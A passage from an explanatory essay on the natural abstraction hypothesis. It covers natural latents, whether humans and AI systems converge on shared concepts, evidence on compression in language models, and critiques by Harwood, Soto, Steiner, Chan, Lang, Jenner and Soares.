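With an 11-bit channel, M could contain the colour and ten bits of the serial number, and the predictions would be just as good as with the colour alone. So the argument needs a pressure to use as little bandwidth as possible, which an upper limit alone may not provide.

The argument changes when no exact natural latent exists. Suppose a system uses one batch of 1,000 flips of a coin of unknown bias to predict a second batch of 1,000. To predict perfectly, it must send the exact number of heads in the first batch, because each number leads to a different prediction. That takes almost 10 bits, of which only 3.9 are about the second batch. With a 4-bit channel, the system could send only which of 16 equal ranges contains the proportion of heads. Its predictions would be about 0.6 bits worse, but the message would contain far less information that concerns only the first batch.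 The system comes close to a natural latent only because its channel is too narrow for perfect prediction. Another system might divide the proportions at different points, so the two systems' messages would match only roughly.

### Robustness to missing inputs

Suppose a system sometimes loses one of its inputs and must compute a variable that has the same value whether it receives X1 or X2. The variable must be a function of X1 alone and also of X2 alone, which makes it redundant, and every redundant latent is a function of the natural latent. In the ticket example, such a variable can contain no information beyond the colour. A system that tracks everything it can in this way will therefore track the colour.

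Robustness alone doesn't make a system track anything, since a constant is perfectly robust. But perfect prediction requires a variable to contain at least the natural latent, and robustness requires it to contain at most that. A single variable that meets both requirements must therefore be the natural latent, up to relabelling. A mind could also use separate variables for prediction and robustness, and then neither needs to be natural. For example, it could predict coin flips from the exact number of heads and use the median when it needs something robust.

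### Six premises

To conclude that a human and an AI share a concept, one needs six premises:

1. The human and the AI make the same predictions about some part of the world. The theorem assumes this, and experiments can test it for particular learners.
2. They divide that part of the world into the same X1 and X2. This is also an assumption that experiments can test.
3. Each has latents that mediate between X1 and X2. This is an assumption, but a mild one for a network that predicts X2 from X1 as well as possible. By the first equation above, any layer that all the information passes through must then mediate.
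4. A natural latent exists over X1 and X2, with small errors and more content than a constant. Proofs and calculations establish this for simple cases, such as strings that share some of their bits. For trees, people and most other things that humans care about, it is an assumption.
5. Learning isolates the natural latent, so that each mind has a variable that matches it. This is an assumption, which the bandwidth and robustness arguments support and experiments have partly tested.
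6. The human's word refers to that natural latent. This is an assumption with some indirect tests. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which latents.

From the first four premises, the theorem proves only translatability. A shared concept also requires the last two.

### Information without a concept

If Bob's latent is a copy of the first ticket, he satisfies the first four premises, but the theorem doesn't require him to sort tickets into red and blue. His latent determines every fact about the ticket equally well, including its colour.

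The theorem doesn't bound the amount of computation the translation needs, which can also be enormous. Suppose each pair of tickets shares a secret bit instead of a colour, and each ticket shows its own randomly encrypted version of the bit. Alice has the key, so her latent is the bit itself, which is an exact natural latent.

Bob has no key, but some encryption schemes let anyone turn one encrypted version of a bit into a fresh one without learning the bit. In Bob's model, the first ticket appears and the machine re-encrypts that ticket's code to make the second. He gives every pair of tickets the same probability as Alice does, and H(Λ^A|Λ^B) = 0, so her bit is a function of his latent. But he can't compute it without breaking the encryption, and the conditional entropy doesn't reflect this because entropy measures uncertainty without regard to computing time.

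Information can determine a fact without making it easy to compute. Encrypted data is one example, though nature rarely encrypts things, and language models provide another. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) studies transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from a list of numbers called the final hidden state. The paper proves that two different prompts almost never lead to exactly the same final hidden state.

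The proof treats the distance between two prompts' final states as a function of the network's weights. This function is smooth enough that it must be either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. It isn't zero everywhere, because for any two prompts some choice of weights gives them different final states. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of producing a collision, where both prompts have the same final state, and ordinary training can't concentrate the weights on a set with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six language models.

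The final state of such a network therefore determines the whole prompt and every function of it. Those functions include any latent that is redundant over the prompt and something else, but also whether the number of letters in the prompt is prime. The translation theorem adds no information here, because its conclusion holds for useful and arbitrary concepts alike. It is more informative about minds that have discarded some of their input.

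Recovering the prompt can still be very hard. Given the hidden states at every position, Nikolaou and colleagues can recover the prompt one position at a time by testing each possible token. For 20 tokens and the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early language model, this takes at most about a million tests. The last state alone also determines the prompt, but trying every 20-token prompt would take about 10^94 tests. They leave finding an efficient method to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), a study of gradient-based searches, also attributes the difficulty to computation, since there is only one correct answer.

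A stricter test of whether a network represents something is whether a simple function, such as a weighted sum of its activations, can recover it. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) applied this kind of test in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, using transformers trained on sequences from known processes with hidden states. An ideal observer of such a process would track the probability that it is in each hidden state. This set of probabilities is called a belief state. They found that the networks' activations represented belief states linearly, even when the possible belief states formed a fractal. The activations also contained information about the whole future, although training rewarded only prediction of the next token. So training can make a good predictive summary easy to recover, though the network may also keep much other information.

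### Does training compress?

The bandwidth argument suits recurrent networks better than transformers. A recurrent network has to fit everything it retains into a state of fixed size, whereas a transformer can access every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that transformers therefore have no built-in pressure to compress the past.

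They restore the pressure by also training the network so that a small second model can predict its next hidden state from the current one and the next token. They prove that if both this prediction and next-token prediction are perfect, the hidden state predicts the entire future as well as the full history does. This is because one can decode the next token from the state, use that token to update the state, and repeat to the end of the text. If X1 is the past and X2 the future, such a state is a mediator.

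The state need not be the smallest mediator, because a state that stored the whole history would also be a mediator. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem shows that an ordinary transformer's final state almost always stores the whole history. The extra training may therefore matter mostly because it makes the information easier to use. Teoh and colleagues also report that it produces more compact representations, which suggests that representations from ordinary training could be compressed further. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) adopts the same method for the same reason.

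Researchers have disagreed for years about whether ordinary training makes a network compress its inputs. In 2015, Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed that a network first learns to fit its data and then discards irrelevant information about the input. Early experiments on small networks seemed to confirm this. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), a review, describes later experiments in which the result depended on the network's activation function. Networks with tanh units, which flatten large values, compressed their inputs, while ReLU layers, which leave positive values unchanged, did not. Compression was also neither necessary nor sufficient for a network to generalise well to new data.

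The best evidence about language models comes from Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*. They estimated how much information a network's representations carry about the preceding text and the following text. In OLMo2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, information about the following text rose first. Then, as the model's predictions began to improve more slowly, it lost information about the preceding text. The 32-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern, but the 1-billion-parameter version never lost much information about the preceding text.

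They also compared 47 open models. The ratio of I(X2;Z) to I(X1;Z), their measure of how well a model compresses, correlated at 0.52 with the model's average score on six benchmarks. I(X2;Z) alone correlated at only 0.08. This doesn't show that compression causes good performance, since better training might produce both.

One can restate these measurements in terms of natural latents. If Z depends only on the preceding text, then

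I(X1;Z) − I(X2;Z) = I(Z;X1|X2)

The right side is one of the two redundancy errors in the stochastic definition. The other, I(Z;X2|X1), is zero. Conklin and colleagues count a model as optimally compressed when the two terms on the left are equal, so in principle their optimum has zero redundancy error. The mediation error is I(X1;X2) − I(X2;Z), the shared information that Z misses. If the mediation error were also zero, Z would be an exact stochastic natural latent.

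But a constant also has no redundancy error, and Conklin and colleagues report that all the models they studied fall well short of capturing all the shared information. Their results therefore support the claim that training discards information that doesn't help prediction, but they don't show that training finds the smallest mediator, which must contain everything the two parts of the text share.

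The measurements are also coarse. Conklin and colleagues couldn't condition on whole texts, so they mostly used single tokens, and never more than four in a row. They used 10,000 samples of web text and grouped hidden states that point in similar directions. Two prompts may lead to slightly different states, which are distinct in the proof but can fall into the same group in the measurement. This is how a model can look compressed even though its final state determines the prompt.

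A network may not need to discard information to isolate a concept. *What Information Does a ResNet Compress?* (2020) suggests that image networks designed to be reversible gradually separate relevant from irrelevant information, so that the last step can ignore the latter. The fifth premise is more plausible if it requires only that the natural latent be easy to pick out, and allows the network to keep the rest of the input.

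### What capable agents must contain

Other researchers have tried to use an agent's performance to prove what it must contain. Their results are often about "world models", a term that *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls ambiguous, since people use it for anything from video generators to learned simulators. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for an estimate of how likely each possible next state is, given the current state and the action taken.

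They recover these probabilities by giving the agent a series of choices. The agent can aim for an action to produce a certain result at most k times in a number of tries, or for it to do so more than k times. A competent agent chooses whichever is more likely. As k increases, the point where the agent switches reveals the probability P of the result. If the agent achieves goals of up to n steps at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, the error is at most

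√(2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)))

For P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is within about 7.5 percentage points of the true probability. Richens and colleagues also proved that no similar bound holds for agents that pursue only immediate results. Such an agent can act perfectly without its choices revealing anything about these probabilities.

Their proof covers agents that see the full state of their environment and never act at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions, but the agent's goals are still about the true state, even if the agent can't see it. Cifuentes notes that if goals are only about what the agent observes, a perfect agent may not need to know the underlying world.

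Unlike the translation theorem, these theorems provide a procedure for extracting the information. But the researcher chooses the list of states in advance. The theorems show that the agent's behaviour determines the probabilities in the researcher's terms, without showing that the agent divides the world into those states. Richens and colleagues make no claim about whether the agent uses the model to plan.

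In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) comes closer to the fifth premise by asking what an agent must remember. The agent bets on what it will observe after a sequence of actions. If its memory treats two histories as the same when they call for opposite bets, it must do badly after at least one of them. Suppose this happens in 10% of test cases, and the right bet would win at least 75% of the time after either history. The agent's average success rate is then at least 3.3% below the best possible.

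Nayebi also proves that if two agents become nearly perfect on the same bets, and neither remembers more than it needs for the confident ones, each agent's memory is a function of the other's. This is close to what the argument for shared concepts needs, but the theorem assumes that the memories are minimal. An agent does worse on the bets if it forgets something useful, but it can remember useless things without penalty. Ordinary transformers remember a great deal that they don't need.

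The agents must also face the same bets. Nayebi points out that no theorem can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions that don't affect how well it achieves its goals. An agent that bets only on the tickets' serial numbers could ignore their colours and lose nothing.

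## The objection that abstractions depend on the observer

Some critics think a mind's concepts depend mostly on what it senses and wants. In *Abstractions are not Natural*, Harwood argues that when minds share concepts, they do so almost entirely because the minds are alike, rather than because of how the world is structured. He supports this with pairs of systems that differ in one respect and end up with different concepts.

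If two systems watch the same scene with the same goals, but one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one, only the first forms the concept of blue. Differences in brains or goals can also lead to different concepts. A tarantula has no concept of Bulgaria, and Harwood doubts that it would acquire one even if it attended lectures on Bulgarian history. Honeybees have a concept of the dance that signals nectar 40 metres away. Humans acquired that concept only after years of study by people who wanted to understand bees.

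Biologists use "Umwelt" for the world as a particular animal senses it. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) argue against the proposal that all sufficiently capable systems converge on universal representations of reality.

Harwood expects defenders to dismiss each of his examples, since nobody claims that a black-and-white camera reveals colour. He objects that every such exception shrinks the "wide variety" of minds that the hypothesis covers, until all that remains is the claim that identical minds share concepts. He suggests that defenders could name an abstraction that survives every change of senses and goals, though he offers to design a mind that lacks whichever one they name. They could also measure how different two minds' goals must be before their concepts diverge. Or they could claim only that the world has an objective set of abstractions,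 and then try to prove that no agent can achieve its goals well without them.

One commenter replied that counting numbers are obviously natural. Another pointed out that deafblind people can use the same abstractions as everyone else, and that some learn to follow speech by feeling the speaker's face. This shows that a mind can learn a concept through different senses, but deafblind people have human brains and learn from people who see and hear.

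As described earlier, Wentworth replied that capable, general-purpose minds converge even if their senses and goals differ. Harwood calls an abstraction natural if many minds actually come to use it, whereas Wentworth calls it natural if the environment makes it available, whether or not a particular mind uses it. The bee's dance can therefore be natural in Wentworth's sense even if hardly any human ever thinks about it. But the hypothesis also includes a claim about what minds learn, and Harwood objects to that claim.

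### Testing the pixel game

Harwood's clearest example is a game on a 6 × 6 board of black and white squares. A player moves a cursor and can flip the colour of the square beneath it. System A scores a point for every black square in the top half and every white square in the bottom half. System B scores a point for every black square in the middle 4 × 4 block and every white square on the rim. If both have to play using short programs, Harwood expects A to form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and B to form "middle" and "rim". A third system that didn't need a short program could play A's game from a list of 36 instructions, one for each square.

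The formal conditions require two observables. Let X1 be the cursor's position, with every square equally likely, and let X2 be the colour that scores a point there. Under A's rules, X1 and X2 each determine which half of the board the cursor is in, so the half is redundant. The half also mediates between them, because it determines X2. It is therefore an exact natural latent with an entropy of 1 bit. This case is easy because X2 is a function of X1.

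The system with the list uses the exact position, which has an entropy of 5.17 bits, as its latent. The position is a mediator and determines the half, as the translation theorem requires, but the system never groups squares into halves. Harwood's comparison of the list with the short program therefore counts against the premise that learning isolates the natural latent, but not against the theorem.

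B's goals cause a different failure. Its natural latent is whether the square is in the middle or on the rim, which has an entropy of 0.99 bits. Each half of the board contains 8 middle squares and 10 rim squares, so B's latent gives no information about A's:

H(half | middle or rim) = 1 bit

Translation fails completely, but this doesn't contradict the theorem either, because the theorem assumes that both agents make the same predictions about the same observables. A and B are predicting different things, since X2 is the colour that scores for A in one model and the colour that scores for B in the other.

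A commenter replied that the answer depends on whether "nature" includes the players. If A and B share a board, A has to predict B's moves and so has a reason to learn "middle" and "rim". The formal conditions give the same result if X2 contains both winning colours. The natural latent then records both the half and whether the square is in the middle, with an entropy of 1.99 bits. Wentworth has also accepted that an unnatural abstraction can become natural if influential agents use it. This is encouraging for alignment, because an AI that has to predict people has a reason to learn their concepts. But it also means that convergence depends on which other agents are in a mind's environment, and that people's concepts have no special standing in a world without people.

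The two cameras cause less trouble than the two goals. A black-and-white picture can be computed from a colour one, so anything that is redundant across two black-and-white pictures is also redundant across the colour versions. By the central theorem, it is then a function of any latent that explains the link between the colour pictures. The system with the better camera therefore has enough information to express the other's natural latents, provided the two systems agree about the black-and-white pictures, but the reverse isn't guaranteed. If an AI senses everything that people sense and more, human concepts can be translated into the AI's, which is the direction that matters most for alignment.

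### Pressure and a single particle

After writing most of his essay, Harwood discovered that Soto had already made a similar case in *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent* (2024), a conversation with Wentworth about the gas example. Soto suggested that pressure is a useful abstraction only because people care about large-scale patterns, and that someone who cared about the exact position of one particle would have no use for it.

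Wentworth disagreed, arguing that pressure, temperature and volume summarise nearly everything the gas's earlier state reveals about its later state, which includes the particle's position. They are therefore still an adequate summary for someone who cares only about that particle. Soto objected that the pressure gives no information about where the particle is in the box, so there is no point in tracking the pressure. Wentworth had already conceded something similar. If an agent cares only about a very fine detail of the position, such as its tenth binary digit, no summary beats a blind guess, and the agent needs no abstraction.

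The formal conditions explain why both had a point. Let X1 be the earlier state and X2 the later one. If a latent mediates between them, it also mediates between X1 and any part of X2, so mediation still holds when the goal changes. Redundancy may fail, because the latent must also be recoverable from the chosen part, and one particle's position reveals almost nothing about the pressure. If the size of the box is fixed, the natural latent between the gas's earlier state and that particle's much later position is approximately a constant. Pressure is sufficient for the unusual goal, as Wentworth said, but it isn't necessary.

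Soto and Wentworth then agreed on more than the title of Soto's post suggests. Both accepted that an agent's senses limit which states of the gas it can tell apart, and that pressure is natural because it summarises what those limited observations can predict. An agent with different senses might have a different summary, so Wentworth doesn't use "natural" to mean independent of every observer.

Soto asked why this didn't undermine Wentworth's hopes for alignment, since an AI might develop a goal about patterns of molecules and reshape its concepts to fit. Wentworth compared such an AI to someone playing a video game who learns how to win only late in the game. Until then, the player has reason to gather resources and information and build general-purpose tools. He expects goals like this to produce minds that track many abstractions and can pick up others when they need them. He also thinks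 people could learn the AI's molecular concepts in the same way, by paying attention to them.

Soto found this reasonable but wanted quantitative arguments for it. The disagreement is therefore about how quickly capable minds outgrow the senses and goals they started with, which the theorem doesn't address.

In the comments, one reader contrasted pressure with the "center point of America", defined as the point with half of the population on either side. Anyone can define such a point, but little else depends on it, whereas most minds that model the world would discover pressure. Soto answered that one can't call a variable useful without choosing what it should be useful for, and that counting how many things it helps predict doesn't avoid the problem. In a gas that follows exact, reversible laws, any grouping of microscopic states, however arbitrary, perfectly predicts some other grouping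 later on. Pressure is special only if some groupings matter more than others. One reason they might is that no realistic instrument could detect most of the arbitrary groupings. This reason applies to a very wide range of observers, but it still depends on what observers can measure.

### Too many natural abstractions

Charlie Steiner, another critic, made two objections in December 2022. He was willing to suppose that some abstractions are natural, but worried that there are too many. People describe one another in many vocabularies, several of which include a concept called "human values". For example, an economist may mean the preferences that explain what people buy, while a friend may mean the principles someone would defend after long reflection. If one of these concepts is natural, Steiner thinks that nearly all of them probably are, and they may even form a continuum. Anyone trying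 to point an AI at the right one would have to choose their examples very carefully.

Steiner objects to the premise that a human's word refers to one particular natural latent that the AI will also pick out. This objection is compatible with the uniqueness theorem, because purchases and moral arguments are different observables and can have different natural latents.

*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions*, a reply to this first objection, treats a concept as more natural the more strongly learning algorithms favour it, giving more weight to efficient algorithms. An AI should then use the most natural version of human values. The reply's guess is that this version is a "minimal latent" that captures what the acceptable versions have in common. One commenter thought this conceded Steiner's point, because the AI would learn something other than the values people want it to have.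 When asked what the minimal latent would be good for, a defender said only that it would be safe for an AI to optimise.

The reply also conflates two meanings of the information that several versions share. It could be the largest latent that is redundant across them or the smallest latent that mediates between them. These are the same only if the versions have a natural latent. For the two fair bits that agree 90% of the time, the largest exactly redundant latent is a constant, which doesn't mediate between them. If different versions of human values are related like this, their exact common core could be empty.

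Another commenter gave the more modest answer that natural abstraction might need to work only for a technical task, such as putting a strawberry on a plate without side effects and then shutting down. People could use such an AI to develop uploads (computer emulations of human minds), which could help with the harder problem of values. Human values would then not need to be natural abstractions, but "side effect" and "shut down" would still need to have clear meanings for the AI.

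### Learners that settle for the first solution

Steiner's second objection, in *Take 5*, is that learners are lazy. Once a neural network has learned one way to solve a problem, learning a second doesn't improve its score, so training does little to produce one. Researchers call this gradient starvation. The abstraction the network learns may then depend on its random starting weights. Encouraging exploration can help, but a network that finds a better method may forget the old one. Steiner expects both humans and networks to miss a sizeable fraction of the abstractions that most agents would find useful.

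The harm depends on which features the learner misses. Suppose that every red ticket in the training data is square and every blue one is round. One network sorts the tickets by colour and another by shape. While this pattern holds, each network's latent is a function of the other's, so ignoring one feature does no harm. If the machine then starts printing red round tickets, the networks will sort them differently. The theorem doesn't cover these tickets, because it applies only to the distribution that the agents agreed on. Steiner therefore disputes the premise that learning isolates the same latent in different minds, and especially the hope that it will keep doing so in new situations.

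He recognised that his objection depends on the meaning of "natural". If natural abstractions are those required for certain tasks, a network that performs those tasks well must have learned them. But he suspects that such abstractions are more like "discrete object" than "human values". Wentworth replied with the intermediate definition given earlier, which already allows for laziness because it excludes abstractions that small improvements can't reach. But that definition makes convergence harder to establish, since evolution and network training start from different places and might get stuck on different solutions.

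### Choices within thermodynamics

Wentworth's favourite example is a gas. He holds that its energy, volume and number of particles summarise it for any observer, including an alien or a superintelligence. In 2026, a critic trained in physics and philosophy argued that even this case depends on an observer's choices. The critic accepted the theorems but disputed the inference from them to a claim about reality. The critic counts an abstraction as natural only if physics alone determines it.

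The main argument is about entropy in physics, which measures how many microscopic states are compatible with a large-scale description. Positions and velocities are continuous, so there are infinitely many such states. To get a finite number, physicists divide the possibilities into cells and count the cells, a procedure called coarse-graining. The laws of classical mechanics don't fix the size of the cells. Entropy calculated from the exact probability distribution stays constant as an isolated gas evolves, so the familiar rise in entropy appears only in a coarse-grained description.

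This argument is weaker against temperature than against entropy. Each particle has three position coordinates and three momentum coordinates, so halving the width of the cells in all six directions adds 6 bits of entropy per particle, whatever the energy of the gas. Temperature depends only on how entropy changes with energy, so it stays the same. Defining energy, volume and particle number doesn't require cells.

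The critic also points out that a gas and a box of radiation both have a temperature, although no single microscopic property is the temperature in both. This is a problem for a microscopic definition of temperature, but Wentworth and Lorell define a natural latent by what two observables share. A gas and a box of radiation in thermal contact can share a temperature while having very little else in common.

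Which large-scale variables to track is a harder question. Thermodynamics describes a whole gas with a few numbers, while hydrodynamics tracks quantities such as density from place to place, and both work. In *What Is a Macrostate?*, an older paper on the same problem, Shalizi and Moore give observers and physics separate roles. Observers start with whatever they can measure and care about. If past measurements would improve their predictions, they add variables until the current state contains all the past information that helps with prediction. Any set of starting measurements has a unique coarsest description at which this process can stop. For a fixed amount of ideal gas, measuring pressure and volume leads to the same states as measuring temperature and entropy.

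This gives a form of objectivity that doesn't require a natural latent. If X1 is the past and X2 the future, Shalizi and Moore's state is the smallest summary of X1 that mediates between them. Any other summary of the past that predicts the future equally well determines the state. But the state may not be recoverable from the future, in which case it isn't redundant. For the cat that moves between two houses with two floors each, the state is the cat's current place. Someone who saw only where the cat went from the next minute onwards would still have 0.47 bits of uncertainty about that place. Two observers who summarise the same past can still translate the state, because neither uses the future as a latent.

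*Topics on Foundations of Physics* (2026) defends large-scale variables by comparing them to what people see through a microscope, which isn't subjective even though the eyepiece has to suit human eyes. The comparison answers the charge that human choices make thermodynamics unreal, but it doesn't establish that other minds would build the same instruments, which the natural abstraction hypothesis needs.

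The critic argues more broadly that physics is a patchwork of theories for different scales. When light passes through a glass of water, it forms bright lines on the table. The theory of light as rays predicts infinite brightness there, while the wave theory predicts finite brightness with fine fringes. Physicists need concepts from both theories to describe the pattern. The critic infers that a mind trained only on quantum simulations or the movements of galaxies might form concepts unlike any of ours. The critic also suspects that today's networks resemble one another partly because they share human data.

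A commenter's informal experiments partly support each side. A network that reached 97% accuracy by memorising its training text learned nothing that transferred to new material. A network of the same design, given too much text to memorise, reached only 42.75% but formed groupings that also worked on novels it hadn't seen. The commenter also found the same training signal useful for gene-expression data, and took this as evidence that shared human data isn't the whole explanation. However, a method can work on both novels and genes without finding the same concepts in them.

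Even if the critic is right about minds trained at other scales, those minds would predict different observables from ours, so the theorem wouldn't apply to them. Wentworth also requires minds to deal with mostly the same environment. The argument counts against the informal claim that all capable minds share one set of abstractions, but it is much weaker against the claim that humans and an AI trained on the human-scale world will share some abstractions.

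## The objection that the mathematics falls short of the hypothesis

Some critics think that minds may well share concepts, but that the mathematics gives little reason to believe they do. The 2023 review by Chan, Lang and Jenner makes this case in the most detail. They saw substantial evidence for many parts of the hypothesis in intuition and everyday examples, but warned readers not to treat the theorems as significant further evidence. Most of the theorems were about how to describe natural abstractions as information that many parts of a system contain, and none showed that different minds learn these abstractions.

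The review appeared nine months before the first essay on natural latents, so it dealt with older results. Wentworth had turned to theory because he couldn't run the experiments he wanted. In a progress report on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he explained that calculating what one part of a chair tells us about a distant part requires averaging over all the noise in between. Even storing the answer is impractical. If a chunk of the chair has 100 patches of wood with 10 possible states each, a full table of probabilities has 10^100 entries. He tried linear approximations, but these describe a system only within a small region, and chaos depends on how the system leaves a region and returns. He then borrowed two tools that physicists use for gases, conserved quantities and exponential-family distributions, and each led to a theorem.

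### The Telephone theorem

The Telephone theorem takes its name from the game in which people whisper a message down a line. Let M0 be the original message and M1, M2 and so on the versions that later players hear. Each version depends only on the one before it, so the versions form a Markov chain. Define

f_t(M_t) = P[M0|M_t]

The function f_t takes M_t and gives the probabilities that someone who knows M_t would assign to each possible value of the original, M0. The theorem is that knowing f_t(M_t) is as good as knowing M_t for working out M0, and that f_t(M_t) converges in probability to a single random variable as t grows.

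The first part is nearly true by definition. For the second, note that I(M0;M_t) can never rise from one player to the next and can never fall below zero, so it must level off. The amount lost between player t and player t+k is

I(M0;M_t) − I(M0;M_{t+k}) = I(M0;M_t|M_{t+k})

Far enough down the line, this is close to zero, so the earlier version adds almost nothing about M0 to the information in the later one. The two versions then give nearly the same probabilities for M0.

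For example, suppose the original is "dish" or "fish" with equal probability, and each player mishears the first letter 10% of the time. The first listener has 0.53 bits of information about the letter, and the tenth has 0.008 bits. If nobody mishears the number of syllables, all the information about that survives. In the physical version, the players are the nested boundaries that Wentworth draws around a system to define "far away".

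Wentworth summed up the theorem as showing that information is either perfectly conserved or completely lost in the long run, and that only deterministic constraints conserve it perfectly. Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that the constraint may hold with probability zero at every step and become exact only in the limit. Wentworth's own example of cutting string illustrates this. Someone cuts two strings to match an original, throws the original away, cuts two more to match each of those, and so on. Each cut adds an error of about 1 mm. After ten rounds a single string is typically off by 3.2 mm, but the average of all 1,024 strings is off by only about 1 mm, and further rounds hardly change that. The average therefore preserves information about the original length indefinitely, although the averages of two successive rounds are never exactly equal.

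One reader objected that real listeners can ask the speaker to repeat a word, so lost information can come back. The theorem allows for this, but the speaker's memory then has to count as part of the message, because a boundary that leaves out the speaker doesn't block every route from the original message to later listeners.

Wentworth hoped the theorem would make abstractions computable, because finding a constraint means solving equations instead of averaging over noise. He also thought it came close to proving abstractability, the claim that a small summary contains all the information that is relevant far away.

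### The generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem

The other theorem is about when small summaries are possible. Suppose a thousand people's heights follow a normal distribution with an unknown mean and variance. The mean and variance of the sample contain everything that the thousand heights reveal about the two unknowns. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. The original Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem covers independent samples from one distribution. Under some technical conditions, it states that a sufficient statistic can stay the same size as the sample grows only if the distribution has the form

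P[x|Θ] = h(x) · exp(f(Θ)·g(x)) / Z(Θ)

Here Θ stands for the unknowns, and Z(Θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Distributions of this form make up the exponential family. The data and the unknowns interact only through the product f(Θ)·g(x). For the normal distribution, g(x) is the pair (x, x²).

Wentworth extended the theorem to variables that influence one another through a sparse network, in which each variable interacts directly with only a few others. Write p_i(Θ) for the probability of variable i given Θ and the variables that directly influence it. If a summary of D numbers contains everything that the variables reveal about Θ, then

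P[X|Θ] = (1/Z(Θ)) · exp(f(Θ)·Σ g_i) · Π p_i(Θ0) · Π_E p_i(Θ)

The sum and the first product run over ordinary variables, and the last product runs over a set of exceptions, E. Θ0 is any fixed reference value, and f and each g_i consist of at most D numbers. If each variable has at most k others in its Markov blanket, there are fewer than k²D exceptions. With k = 6 and D = 3, a network of a million variables has fewer than 108 exceptions. The summary must also be a smooth function of the data, because otherwise one could pack a thousand numbers into one by interleaving their digits.

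Wentworth hoped to show that distant parts of the world follow this form, with the constraints from the Telephone theorem as the features g_i. Physicists already describe a gas this way, using its energy. If he was right, a mind or a computer could store a few features instead of an impossibly large table. In 2022 he thought he had a proof, but he later told Chan, Lang and Jenner that it was wrong and that he gave the statement itself an 80% chance of being false.

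### Why the summaries need not be small

Neither theorem shows that a small summary exists. The Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem assumes one, and the summary in the Telephone theorem can be as large as the original message. For example, copying a 4.7-gigabyte film without error creates a deterministic constraint of nearly 40 billion bits.

After proving the Telephone theorem, Wentworth wrote that abstractability was "now basically proven", though he added that he hadn't yet dealt with the dimension of the summary. Chan, Lang and Jenner replied that low dimension was the whole claim. Wentworth agreed that he had been overexcited. He had assumed from physics, where a gas has only a few conserved quantities, that deterministic constraints would be low-dimensional in practice. He now thought this assumption was "arguably not true in general at all".

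Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a harsher review later the same month and identified a related gap. Even if distant parts of the world share only a few numbers, Θ, it may take more than a few numbers to summarise what someone's observations reveal about Θ. The Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, is a standard example. Its centre is one unknown number, but no smooth summary smaller than the full sorted list of measurements contains everything they reveal about it. Soares thought the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem came close to assuming its conclusion, because explaining why small summaries exist is most of the work. Wentworth accepted that this was a large gap and that he had kept confusing a small Θ with a small summary of the observations.

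### Results that need infinitely many variables

Soares wanted the project to succeed. He imagined predicting the velocity of one numbered particle in a gas after a long time. Someone who could simulate every collision exactly could predict it correctly. Anyone who couldn't, including a superintelligence, could do no better than a standard distribution that depends on the gas's average energy. Even a superintelligence would therefore need the concept of energy, and Soares hoped that "window" and "tree" might be a little like it.

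He then examined a theorem meant to extend the idea beyond gases. It starts with an infinite collection of variables. One repeatedly picks a variable and redraws its value at random, given the values of all the others. Let F be all the information that survives this process for ever. The claim is that for any finite-entropy function f(X) and any sequence of distinct variables Xσ1, Xσ2 and so on,

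I(f(X); Xσk, Xσk+1, … | F) → 0 as k grows

Anyone who knows F therefore learns almost nothing more about f(X) from variables far along the sequence. Soares accepted this but couldn't find a version that worked for a finite collection. He considered the lack of one fatal because the world contains finitely many windows.

The coin of unknown bias illustrates the problem. Suppose we repeatedly redraw one of 2,000 flips given the rest. If the other 1,999 include k heads, the new flip is heads with probability (k+1)/2001. This is never 0 or 1, so any sequence can eventually turn into any other, and no information about the original sequence lasts for ever. F is therefore constant, although the two halves of the sequence share 3.9 bits about the bias. With infinitely many flips, the long-run proportion of heads never changes, so F contains the exact bias. In the finite case, the information is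 lost slowly, and the correlation between the original and current number of heads takes about two million redraws to fall to 37%. A useful finite theorem would have to describe what lasts a long time rather than for ever.

Chan, Lang and Jenner made the same complaint about the Telephone theorem. The speed of a spinning gear matters to someone a few feet away, but noise erases that information before it reaches another galaxy. Most concepts people use are like this, so a theorem about infinite distance leaves them out. Wentworth agreed, and said he had written only proof sketches partly because he didn't yet know the right way to handle finite cases, which had turned out harder than he expected.

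### Variables, learners and experiments

The definitions also depend on how one divides a system into variables. Suppose two particles on a line have normally distributed positions with equal variances and a correlation of 0.99. The positions share 2.8 bits of information. The same particles can be described by their midpoint and the displacement between them, and these two variables are independent, so they share no information. Wentworth replied that physics is local, so it makes no sense to use variables that mix distant places, and a mind's senses won't present the world that way. The reviewers answered that physicists often describe many particles by their centre of mass and each particle's displacement from it. They also doubted that one could limit changes of variables to local ones, since many small overlapping changes can add up to a global one.

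Chan, Lang and Jenner found no theorem showing that evolution or training under stated conditions produces minds that use natural abstractions. They also noted that information theory doesn't measure how hard it is to extract information, the problem that encrypted tickets illustrate. Wentworth agreed with both points and said that the way minds encode abstractions had become his main subject.

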